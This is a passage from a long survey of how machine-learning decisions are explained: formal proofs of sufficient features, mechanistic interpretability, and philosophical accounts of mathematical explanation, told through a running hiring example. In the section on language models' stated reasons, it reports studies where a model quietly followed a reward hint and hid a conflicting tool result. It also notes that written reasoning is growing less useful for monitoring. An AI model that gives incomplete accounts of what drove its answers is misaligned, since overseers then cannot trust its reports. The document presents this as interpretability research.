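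Their method finds a minimal set by starting with all the features and trying to remove them one at a time. For Nora, it could go like this:

1. Let the break take any value. The score stays at 12, so the break can go.
2. Let tenure vary as well. With three years she would get the job, so tenure has to stay.
3. Let the test score vary instead. With a score of 10 she would get the job, so the test has to stay.

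For a larger model, a program called a solver has to answer each of these questions. It receives the model as a set of equations and either finds an input that changes the decision or proves that none exists. It needs no training data or sample of applicants.

Many neural networks consist of ReLU units, which output a weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Ignatiev and colleagues write each unit as

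weighted sum = y − s, where y ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, and at least one of them is 0

Here y is the unit's output, and s absorbs any negative sum. The solver has to check both cases for each unit, a positive or a negative sum, so the number of combinations can double with every unit added.

The order in which the method tries to remove features can change the explanation. When Ignatiev and colleagues worked through pictures of handwritten digits from top to bottom, the explanation kept mostly the lower part of the picture. Starting with the pixels furthest from the centre gave a different explanation of the same decision. Both were correct, but a person might find only one helpful.

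### From proofs to counterfactuals

Sufficient reasons are closely related to counterfactual explanations. Nora could reverse the decision by changing only her tenure or only her test score, so a set of features that guarantees her rejection must include both. In general, a sufficient set must include at least one feature from every set of features that could be changed to reverse the decision.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, use this connection to produce counterfactuals that are guaranteed to hold even if some other features vary. They first find a change that reverses the decision, then work out which other features must stay as they are. Nora would learn that with three years of tenure and the same test score she would get the job, whatever her career break. An ordinary counterfactual guarantees the new decision only for one exact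 set of inputs.

### How large a model the proofs can handle

Finding a minimal set takes at most one question per feature, but finding the smallest possible set can take exponentially many. Each question can also be slow to answer. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that the calculations are often intractable for neural networks and combinations of trees, so researchers have concentrated on easier types such as single trees, linear models and additive models. These types also tend to be the easiest for people to read. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) extends the work to additive models whose curves are neural networks.

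For large image networks, researchers usually weaken the guarantee by letting the other pixels change only slightly instead of taking any value. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) also merge units that behave alike, so that a set of pixels sufficient for the smaller network is sufficient for the original. In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) save time by calculating bounds on the output and removing many pixels at once.

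| Work | Model | Other features may take | Average time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatiev and colleagues, 2018 | Network with 15 or 20 hidden units, two kinds of digit | Any value | 53 seconds |
| Ignatiev and colleagues, 2026 | 50 boosted trees per class, tables with 7–60 features | Any value | 1.5 seconds |
| Bassan and colleagues, 2025 | Network for traffic signs | Nearby values | 2.8 hours |
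| Boumazouza and colleagues, 2026 | Small convolutional network for traffic signs | Nearby values | 7 seconds, or 138 for a minimal set |

The two traffic-sign results come from different networks, so the times aren't directly comparable. Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a compact version of ResNet, a deeper type of image network. These methods are still far from being able to handle language models. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), a solver checked a circuit with three connections in a modified model the size of GPT-2, on 1,280 prompts.

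Restricting how much the features can vary makes the explanation less informative. If Nora's tenure could vary by only half a year and her test score by half a point, she would score at most 13.5. Her rejection would then be certain without fixing any feature, so the explanation would list no features.

Without that restriction, the explanations can be long. The digit explanations from 2018 kept 64% of the pixels on average. In the 2026 experiments on tables, which had 27 features on average, explanations contained about nine features for the boosted trees and 20 for small neural networks. Few people would find a list of 20 features helpful, even if it is a correct proof.

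Faster methods that test samples of inputs instead of proving sufficiency are unreliable. Bassan and colleagues checked two of them on three image datasets, and at most 25% of the sets the methods identified as sufficient actually were.

A proof also takes the model as given. Nora could know the company's whole formula, have a proof that it rejects her, and still not know why the company doesn't use the formula that gives tenure and test points equal weight, under which she would have been hired. The proof would be just as valid if someone had picked the weights at random.

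## Mechanisms inside neural networks

Nobody can read the billions of weights in a large neural network the way Nora can read the company's formula. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out how such a network computes its output from its input. They look for meaningful patterns in its internal activity, trace how these patterns affect one another, and change them to see whether the output changes as expected.

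A network can compute even the company's formula in more than one way. Each of these two networks has two hidden units, which lie between the inputs and the output.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 2 × tenure | tenure + test |
| Unit 2 | test | tenure |
| Output | unit 1 + unit 2 | unit 1 + unit 2 |
| Units for Nora (tenure 2, test 8) | 4 and 8 | 10 and 2 |
| Units for Aron (tenure 3, test 8) | 6 and 8 | 11 and 3 |

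The two networks give every applicant the same score, including 12 points for Nora and 14 for Aron. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. "The network doubles tenure and adds the test score" is behaviourally faithful to both networks, but it describes the steps of only the first.

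### Finding features in internal activity

The simplest tool is a linear probe. A researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activity of one layer as a list of numbers, and looks for a weighted sum of those numbers that predicts some property of the input. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a model with three neurons whose average activity on text about cats is 0.8, 0 and 0.35. Those numbers define a direction, and the researcher can measure how far the activity for a new text points in that direction.

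A probe can show that a layer contains some information, but not that the network uses it. The network never receives applicants' career breaks as an input, but a probe on the unit that encodes tenure could still predict them better than chance, because short tenure is correlated with long breaks.

Probes can also detect only the concepts that researchers thought to test for. Researchers would like a full list of the patterns a network uses, which they call features (called internal features here, to distinguish them from inputs such as tenure and test score). Single neurons seemed unsuitable as the items on this list because many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network uses combinations of neurons to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Four neurons, for example, form six pairs. Neurons 1 and 2 together might represent "cat", 1 and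 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", which leaves three pairs for other concepts.

A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such combinations. It is a second network that rebuilds a layer's activity from a long list of internal features, only a few of which may be active at once. Training makes this sum as small as possible:

squared difference between original and rebuilt activity + λ × total activity of the internal features

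Researchers then label each internal feature by looking at the texts that activate it most. Barez and colleagues point out that some features never activate, some duplicate others, and retraining from different random weights can produce a different set. The labels can also oversimplify. According to Astral Codex Ten, a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion.

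Neurons may be easier to interpret than most researchers believed. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity. The estimate is based on preliminary audits. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the work important but warns against comparing the 90% directly with an earlier figure of 1.7%. He also doubts the result means that researchers will soon solve interpretability.

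### Replacing activity during a run

To test whether a network uses a pattern, researchers replace the pattern while the network is running. They might run the first network on Aron's application, record the value of unit 1, then run Nora's application with Aron's value in that unit. Her score rises from 12 to 14, so unit 1 accounts for the whole difference between their scores. In the second network, the same replacement raises her score only to 13, because each unit contributes one of the two points. This method intervenes on a variable inside the program instead of on an input.

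A circuit is a set of units and connections in the network that is enough to produce some behaviour. Researchers can find one by testing which parts affect the output, then run the circuit without the rest of the network. The circuit error is the share of inputs for which the circuit and the full network give different answers.

Circuits can be small. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a language model, mostly in its early layers, can reproduce the full model's most probable next words. But the circuit researchers find may depend on the examples they use. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes earlier work in which a standard method found markedly different circuits for the same behaviour after researchers paraphrased the prompts.

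### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by the company Anthropic, completes "calc: 36+59=". They worked in six steps:

1. They trained a substitute for the model's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks of neurons that process each word separately. Like a sparse autoencoder, the substitute uses a few active internal features at a time, but it learns to reproduce what the blocks compute. The largest version had 30 million internal features, with an average of 235 active for each word or piece of a word.
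2. They ran the prompt and added a correction wherever the substitute's output differed from the original. They also froze attention, the mechanism that moves information between words, as it was in the original run.
3. With attention frozen, the input to each internal feature is a simple sum. The contribution of one feature to another is the first one's activity times the weight between them. A diagram of all these contributions is an attribution graph.
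4. They removed the parts of the graph with the least influence on the answer.
5. They labelled the remaining internal features by hand and grouped similar ones.
6. They changed groups of features in the original model and checked whether the effects matched the graph.

The graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. On one path, features for numbers ending in 6 and 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. On another, features for the approximate size of the two numbers activated a feature for sums near 92. Together, these two sum features led to the answer 95. The model combined several rough rules instead of following one procedure.

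When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened, the path for size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. But when they suppressed the final 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that adding 6 and 6 would suggest. The graph was more reliable for predicting which part of the answer would change than for predicting its new value.

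How much of a model's behaviour such graphs account for depends on the measure. On a smaller model with 18 layers, the largest substitute, without corrections, chose the same next word as the original for 50% of the test prompts. The test excluded the easiest cases by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence. In one sample graph, the corrections, which nobody can interpret, supplied only a fifth of the input to the most important nodes. But their influence adds up along a path, so only 61% of the influence on the output came from the words of the prompt, and the other 39% came from corrections.

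Simplifying a graph makes it less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, and a version with 27 nodes scored 0.58. A score of 1 would mean no corrections or missing nodes. The graphs also don't show why attention moved information from one word to another.

The corrections make the substitute's output match the original's exactly on the prompt under study, but the two may still work differently inside. To check, Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects were similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

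This method is partly data-driven. The researchers need data to find the internal features, but they calculate the connections between them from the weights, then intervene to check the result. Weights alone were misleading because two features can have a strong connection but never be active together. For example, many of the strongest connections of a feature for naming games had no clear link to games. Far more of the strongest connections made sense once the researchers accounted for how often the features were active together.

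### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a standard for deciding whether a small causal model correctly describes a complicated network. A mapping translates the network's activity into values of the model's variables. Running part of the network and then translating the result must give the same value as translating first and then running the corresponding part of the model, including after interventions.

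Researchers often measure this with interchange intervention accuracy:

share of replacements after which the account and the network give the same output

One account of the company's network is "double tenure, then add the test score". Under this account, replacing Nora's doubled tenure with Aron's should give 14. The first network gives 14 if unit 1 represents doubled tenure. The second network gives 13 whichever unit the analyst replaces, so the account seems to fail.

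But the analyst could also use a mapping that combines the units. In the second network, doubled tenure equals twice unit 2, and the test score equals unit 1 minus unit 2. To change doubled tenure to Aron's value while keeping Nora's test score, the analyst sets the units to 11 and 3, which gives 14. The account now passes for the second network as well. Whether it is correct therefore depends on which mappings the analyst allows. Some search methods allow combinations of units.

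### Several circuits that pass the same tests

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether the usual criteria identify a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

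The network was small enough for the researchers to test every circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, there were about 536 ways to interpret a circuit's units as logical steps that fitted their activity. The researchers also started with two candidate algorithms and searched the network for them. They found both, with a total of 159 mappings that achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

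Redundancy is one way this can happen. If the company's network calculated Nora's score in two separate units and hired anyone for whom either unit reached 14, each unit alone would produce all the right decisions and so would pass as the circuit.

Larger networks had more explanations. When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of each hidden layer from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, but going beyond four tasks did not reduce it further. These networks were tiny, and a language model that has to do thousands of tasks may have less room for redundancy. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

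Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. Having many explanations may not matter if each one predicts the network's behaviour and helps people control it. That is reasonable for an engineer. It is less reasonable for an applicant who wants to know whether the network estimated the length of her career break, if only some of the valid explanations include that step. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem either, because simplicity didn't narrow the explanations to one in the experiments. A stricter use of causal abstraction might help, as it would require an explanation to cover all the network's internal states and to justify leaving out any part.

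Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has one correct explanation, in terms of its own learned structure, and that other explanations match it more or less closely. Even if they are right, researchers still need a test that identifies this explanation, and the tests Méloux and colleagues used cannot do so. *Certified Circuits* addresses a different weakness by proposing guarantees that a circuit will remain stable when the examples change. A method could meet that standard by finding the same one of the 85 circuits every time, whether or not it is the correct one.

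### Reasons that a language model gives

A company could also ask a language model to assess applicants and explain its recommendations. The explanations would be easy to read, but they would be more generated text and might not match how the model reached its recommendations.

One way to test a model's stated reasons is to change something in the input. If the answer changes but the stated reasons don't include the change, they are missing a cause. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. When they asked for a random odd number, the model always gave one. When they added a line of code suggesting that even numbers would earn a reward, the model almost always gave an even number but never mentioned the reward. The researchers describe this behaviour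 as brittle.

A company could run the same test on Nora's application by submitting it with and without the career break. If the recommendation changed but the model cited only her tenure both times, its stated reasons would be incomplete. If the recommendation stayed the same, the test would prove less, since the model might be using something that the company hadn't thought to change.

Stated reasons can also leave out conflicting evidence. In another test, Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model answered 491 without mentioning the tool's result. An attribution graph indicated that the model had already computed an answer ending in 91 before it used the tool, and that this computation influenced its final answer more than the tool's result did.

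The problem may be getting worse. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

### Translating activity into text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried to get explanations in words from the model's activity instead of from its answers. Their natural language autoencoder consists of two language models. One receives the activity at a single word and writes a description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activity. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction:

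variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activity)

A value of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the mean, and 1 means it is perfect. The trained systems reached 0.6 to 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered the value only slightly, so the two models probably did not rely on a hidden code.

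But this training doesn't directly reward true statements, and many descriptions contained false ones. When the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no similar record for checking claims about what the model was planning.

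They can test those claims by intervening. When Opus 4.6 began a rhyming couplet about a carrot, the description of its activity at the end of the first line mentioned "rabbit", which the model then used as its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit theme in the description to a mouse theme, converted both versions back into activity, and added the difference to the model's own activity. This worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes.

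That edit might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. The test with odd and even numbers avoids this problem. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, the model gave odd numbers much more often. This is better evidence that the description captured something that affected the answer.

The descriptions have also helped researchers find the source of a fault. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions of its activity mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the user were really a Russian speaker. The researchers then looked for training examples that could cause this, and found some whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language.

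### Changing priorities

Large companies now focus less on explaining whole networks. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure practical progress. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. The team had aimed to break networks down completely into understandable parts, but now prioritises work likely to improve safety within 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour and finding its causes. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that translate network activity into text, though Lindsey says they are not reliable enough to be the main defence.

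Barez and colleagues surveyed the field in November 2026 and think it is still unclear whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Partial knowledge of a mechanism may be enough to catch a fault like the answers in Russian. It is less satisfactory as an explanation of a decision, because the missing part could contain the reason that mattered to the person affected.

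### What a mechanism could tell Nora

If the company gave whole CVs to a language model, deleting the line about Nora's break would leave a three-year gap between her jobs, and the model might respond to the gap instead. A researcher who found an internal feature for career breaks could suppress it and leave the CV unchanged. If the recommendation changed, that would be better evidence that the break had counted against her than the model's stated reasons. If the recommendation stayed the same, the model might still be using the break through another internal feature.

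Knowing the mechanism of the two small networks would not help Nora, because she would need the same extra year of tenure whichever one the company used. It also would not reveal causes outside the program, so she would not learn, for example, whether her break shortened her tenure.

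## Explanations from mathematics and design

Before the company trained its model, it decided how to describe people in numbers, whose records to use, what to predict and which kind of error to minimise. If it had made any of these choices differently, Nora might have got the job. Attributions, counterfactuals and proofs don't show this, because they start from the finished formula.

### Turning a person into numbers

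The company counts only years in earlier jobs as tenure. Suppose it had also counted years spent caring for relatives, and that none of the four past employees had any. Their records and the formula would not change. But if Nora had spent her three-year break caring for a relative, she would have 5 years of tenure and a score of 2 × 5 + 8 = 18. "Your tenure was too short" is an accurate explanation of her rejection, but it leaves out the company's decision about what counts as tenure.

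Kasirzadeh calls explanations that cite such decisions representational. In one version of the example, Nora has overcome extremely difficult circumstances, but nobody can infer this from the features the algorithm uses. Kasirzadeh argues that because people have good reason to think her history matters for the job, they should reject an explanation that cites only those features.

Kasirzadeh also doubts that a neural network could represent some human qualities. In 2019, a Rhode Island judge called a 96-year-old "a good man" and dismissed his speeding charge. The man had been driving his son, who had cancer, to the doctor. This example is less convincing now that language models can take the man's whole story as input. But the objection still applies to models like the company's, which give the same score to any two people with the same tenure and test result.

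### Choosing whose records to use

In *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, Buijsman gives the example of face recognition systems that were far less accurate for people with darker skin. The training data consisted mostly of light-skinned faces, and training on more representative data reduced the gap significantly. A heat map of one misidentified face could not have revealed this cause, because the problem was photographs missing from the training data.

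The company's records have a similar gap. B is the only past employee with less than four years of tenure, so the company's evidence about people like Nora comes from one person. Leaving out B's record shows how much it influenced Nora's score, but not what the formula would have been if the company had hired more people with short tenure, because nobody knows what ratings they would have received.

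### Predicting costs instead of illness

The company predicts managers' ratings because it has no direct measure of how well people work. Suppose B's manager was unfair, and B deserved a rating of 16 instead of 8. The formula "test + 10" would then exactly match the ratings all four employees deserved, and it would give Nora 18 points. In that case, she lost the job because the company predicted managers' ratings rather than how well people work.

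A real case of this kind comes from American health care, where algorithms identify patients with complex needs so that health systems can offer them extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had data that outsiders rarely get: the algorithm's inputs, scores and target, and patients' later health. They compared 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

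The algorithm didn't use race. But among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically selected people for the programme, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients 3.8. At the same score, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes, anaemia and kidney problems.

This happened because the algorithm was designed to predict how much a patient's care would cost the following year. It did this about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, care cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to get care, and that distrust and doctors' biases also play a part. An accurate prediction of costs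 therefore underestimated how ill Black patients were.

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally healthy at the margin. The share of Black patients among those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No algorithm could be expected to achieve this, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which nobody knows in advance.

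The researchers therefore also trained new models in the same way but with different targets. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% were Black when it predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. The model that predicted illness was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients, since those it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected by predicted cost.

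This is strong evidence that the choice of target mattered, because the researchers changed nothing else. The number of recorded illnesses is also an imperfect measure of need, since people who seldom see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

The hospital asked doctors to consider enrolling patients who scored above the 55th percentile, so doctors could have corrected the scores. But 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, only slightly more than the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been selected at random. Selecting those with the most predicted illnesses would have raised the share to 26.9%.

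According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined costs and illness, which reduced the bias by more than four-fifths on one measure. Comparing targets may not require many records. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) used data on 1,024 patients to identify which of three possible targets would produce the least bias.

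An attribution might show a patient who missed out that low medical spending had reduced her score. That could be true, but to understand what went wrong, she would also need to know that the score predicts spending.

### Squared or absolute error

The company minimised the sum of squared errors. It could instead have minimised the sum of absolute errors, which ignores whether an error is positive or negative but doesn't square it. These are the results for four formulas:

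| Formula | Errors for A, B, C and D | Sum of absolute errors | Sum of squared errors | Nora's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × tenure + test | −2, −2, +2, +2 | 8 | 16 | 12 |
| 1.5 × tenure + 1.5 × test − 1 | −1, −3, +1, +3 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| tenure + test + 4 | 0, −4, +2, +2 | 8 | 24 | 14 |
| test + 10 | 0, −8, 0, 0 | 8 | 64 | 18 |

No formula of this type can have a sum of absolute errors below 8. A and B together have 8 years of tenure and 12 test points, and so do C and D. Any weighted sum plus a constant therefore gives the two pairs the same total score. But the managers gave A and B 24 points in total and C and D 32, so the absolute errors must add up to at least 8.

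Squaring penalises one large error more than several small ones with the same total. The sum of squares is smallest when all four errors have size 2, and only the company's formula achieves that. All four formulas have the same total absolute error. The formulas that tie for the lowest absolute error give Nora from 6 to 18 points, so the company would need another rule to choose between them. Using absolute error wouldn't have guaranteed her the job, but using squared error ruled out every formula that would have given it to her.

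Squared error has a statistical justification if ratings scatter around the formula's predictions in a bell curve, because least squares then finds the weights that make the observed ratings most probable. Kasirzadeh cites the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent random influences approximately follows such a curve. The four ratings here are too few to check for a bell curve. Kasirzadeh also cites "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method is best for every problem, so mathematics alone can't prove that the company chose well.

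Exact ties are unlikely with thousands of records, but the choice of error measure can still decide individual cases if many models have nearly the lowest error (a large Rashomon set).

### Explanations without causes

Kasirzadeh regards mathematical and optimality explanations as non-causal, drawing on a debate in the philosophy of science. Mathematics often just helps describe causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* illustrates this with the calculation of why Halley's comet has an orbit of 75 years. The debate is about cases in which the mathematics itself seems to be the explanation.

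*What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?* (Lange, 2013) describes a mother who fails to share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, because 23 isn't divisible by 3. Another example is Königsberg, where seven bridges connected four areas of land and nobody managed to walk across every bridge exactly once. Such a walk has to leave an area as often as it enters it, unless the walk starts or ends there, so at most two areas can have an odd number of bridges. In Königsberg all four did, since one had five bridges and the others had three each.

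These explanations can mention causes. The number of strawberries is a cause of the mother's failure, since she would have succeeded with 24. But Lange argues that the explanation works by showing that success was impossible, not by describing causes. On his account, the impossibility is stronger than any that the laws governing particular forces could impose. The question itself fixes the conditions, so if a bridge collapsed during a walk, the walk wouldn't count as an attempt to cross those seven bridges.

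The lower limit of 8 on the company's total error has the same kind of explanation. It follows from the four records and the form of the formula, whatever program or computer the company uses.

Craver and Povich, in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, object that Lange's account doesn't capture the direction of explanation. If the mother gives each of her three children 7 strawberries and has 2 left, arithmetic implies that she started with 23. But the way she shared them doesn't explain why she had 23, so mathematical necessity alone isn't enough for an explanation.

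### Optimality in biology and in hiring

Kasirzadeh also relies on optimality explanations in biology, some of which philosophers consider non-causal. One concerns cicadas, insects whose life cycles last a prime number of years. A 12-year cycle would coincide with a predator's four-year cycle every 12 years, but a 13-year cycle would do so only every 52 years. Another concerns honeycombs. Hexagons divide a flat surface into equal areas with the shortest total length of wall, so bees that build them save wax.

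Lange considers both explanations causal, because they describe how natural selection favoured certain insects. The explanation is purely mathematical only for a narrower question, such as why no other way of dividing a honeycomb into equal areas would need less wax.

The company's formula can be analysed in the same way. Mathematics alone explains why no other formula has a smaller squared error on these records. The errors must total at least 8, and equal errors have the smallest sum of squares. But the company uses the formula because someone ran a program that searched for the smallest squared error, which is a causal explanation with a mathematical step. Lange objects to calling such explanations distinctively mathematical, since many ordinary scientific explanations include a mathematical step. Nora's question is about what the company did, so Lange's analysis supports Kasirzadeh less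 than the strawberry example might suggest.

### Whether the choice of error measure is a cause

On one common view of causation, X is a cause of Y if a suitable intervention on X would change Y. If the company had told the program to minimise absolute error and, in case of a tie, to give tenure as little weight as possible, the program would have chosen "test + 10", which ignores tenure, and Nora would have got the job. The company's choice of squared error was therefore a cause of her rejection. Experiments by Obermeyer and colleagues support the same conclusion about the choice of target, since retraining the model on a different target changed which patients it selected.

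Kasirzadeh doesn't answer this objection directly, but argues that mathematical facts define how an algorithm reasons. On that view, squared error is part of what the training program is, rather than something that acts on it. That seems right for the step from squared error to the formula, because the weights follow mathematically once the records and the error measure are fixed. But the company's decision to use squared error was an event, and the company could have chosen a different measure.

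One of Kasirzadeh's own examples also looks causal. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed partly because its control system relied on one sensor. When the sensor failed, the system kept pushing the plane's nose down. The poor design helps explain the crash because a more robust design would probably have prevented it.

### Facts that hold for every model

Developers usually train neural networks with backpropagation, which calculates how the error changes with each weight. It uses the chain rule, which multiplies rates of change along a path. If a neuron's output rises 3 times as fast as a weight, and the error rises 4 times as fast as the output, the error rises 12 times as fast as the weight. Kasirzadeh argues that because backpropagation depends on the chain rule, a full explanation of a network's decision has to include the rule.

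But the chain rule is also true of a network that would hire Nora, so it can't explain why she was rejected rather than hired. Including a fact in a derivation doesn't make it explanatory. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) describes this as a known problem with an older theory, on which explaining something means deducing it from laws and particular conditions. One can deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the pole's height and the sun's angle, and the deduction is still valid if one adds a remark about the weather.

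Kasirzadeh replies that the chain rule answers a different why-question, namely why anyone should trust the equations of backpropagation, but doesn't claim that every recipient needs this information.

Räz (2024) partly supports this reply in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*. He points out that the contrast in a why-question can be with a different model, data set or training method rather than a different input. This helps the case for squared error more than the case for the chain rule, because the company could have chosen another error measure but not another chain rule.

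The chain rule also guarantees less than Kasirzadeh suggests. It ensures that backpropagation calculates the rates of change correctly, but not that the trained network will be accurate. Räz calls it an open question why training so often finds a good solution instead of getting stuck at a poor one. Researchers have proofs for some simple networks, but those proofs may not explain the more complicated networks that people use.

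Facts that hold for every model are better at explaining what models have in common. Buijsman gives the example of a theorem about fairness, which applies to tests that estimate a person's risk of carrying a disease. Suppose that 20% of women and 10% of men are carriers. One might want three things from the test:

- The average estimate is correct for each sex, so it is 20% for women and 10% for men.
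- Carriers get the same average estimate, c, whether they are women or men.
- Non-carriers also get the same average estimate, n, whether they are women or men.

Together these require

0.2c + 0.8n = 0.2 and 0.1c + 0.9n = 0.1

The only solution is c = 1 and n = 0, which means the test is always right and completely certain. Every imperfect test must therefore fail at least one of the requirements. Examining the weights of a particular test might show how it fails, but it would make the failures of different tests look like a coincidence. Lange makes the same argument about pendulums that have different parts but share a mathematical property.

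### Mathematical objects or physical processes

Whether explanations of a model can be causal also depends on what a model is. Buijsman quotes Erasmus and colleagues, who describe a network that analyses mammograms as a physical process in which signals pass between layers and cause the output. Buijsman disagrees, arguing that a model is a mathematical function and that software is distinct from any copy of it on a particular computer. A clerk with a pencil and a laptop would both calculate 12 for Nora through very different physical processes. Schuster and Boge likewise find it strange to say that changing a model's assumptions "causes" its results to change if the results follow by deduction.

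This view still allows what-if questions. Buijsman says that the output depends on the input, and that the function depends on the training data and method, but that neither dependence is causal. The usual conditions for an intervention still apply with the word "cause" removed, so researchers can keep using methods from causal inference. Nora can still find out what she would have scored with three years of tenure.

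The direction of explanation is harder to account for, as it was with the strawberries. Anyone who knows Nora's score of 12 and her test result of 8 can calculate her tenure, but her score doesn't explain her tenure. Buijsman answers that a program has to process its inputs before it can produce an output. But Buijsman accepts that this order may come from causes in the computers that run the program, so the mathematical view may depend on the physical one to explain the direction. The answer also doesn't work for general results such as the fairness theorem, which aren't procedures a computer carries out in order.

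Each view suits a different question. Mathematics is enough to explain why the formula gives Nora 12 points. Explaining why the company rejected her also requires assuming that the computer worked properly. If a fault had reversed the digits and produced a score of 21, the company would have hired her, and the formula would not explain why.

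## What people learn and what the law requires

An explanation can be correct and still leave Nora with false beliefs about the decision. Researchers test for this by giving people explanations and a task, such as predicting what the model will do with a new case, judging whether a decision was fair, or noticing a wrong answer.

### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) compared five kinds of explanation with 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The first was LIME, and the second was Anchor, which finds a rule that almost always leads to the same prediction. The third shows a path of small changes that ends in a different prediction, the fourth comes from a prototype network, and the fifth combines the other four. The students predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations. One model classified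 film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether people earned over $50,000 a year. Half of the models' predictions were wrong, so students couldn't succeed just by knowing the right answer.

Without explanations, the students predicted 63% of outputs correctly for reviews and 71% for incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points. Prototypes raised it by about 10 points when students had to say how a change to the case would affect the output. None of the other methods clearly helped. The combination got some of the highest ratings from students but improved their predictions of incomes by only 0.3 points. In general, the students' ratings of an explanation didn't predict whether they answered correctly.

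Those two gains are uncertain because Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one in 20 would look significant by chance. Most of the margins of error were around 10 points, so the other methods may also have helped somewhat.

A newer and larger experiment gave more encouraging results for attributions. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 335 people to predict the outputs of models with five features. Some saw no explanations, some saw how important each feature was, and some also saw whether it counted for or against the prediction. People who had practised with either kind of explanation generally predicted better than those who had seen none, even when the explanations were no longer on the screen.

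That is better evidence of learning than their results with the explanations in view. Signed attributions almost reveal the answer because people can add up the bars, as these participants did. The researchers had excluded another 165 people who failed a comprehension test, so the results apply only to people who could read the display.

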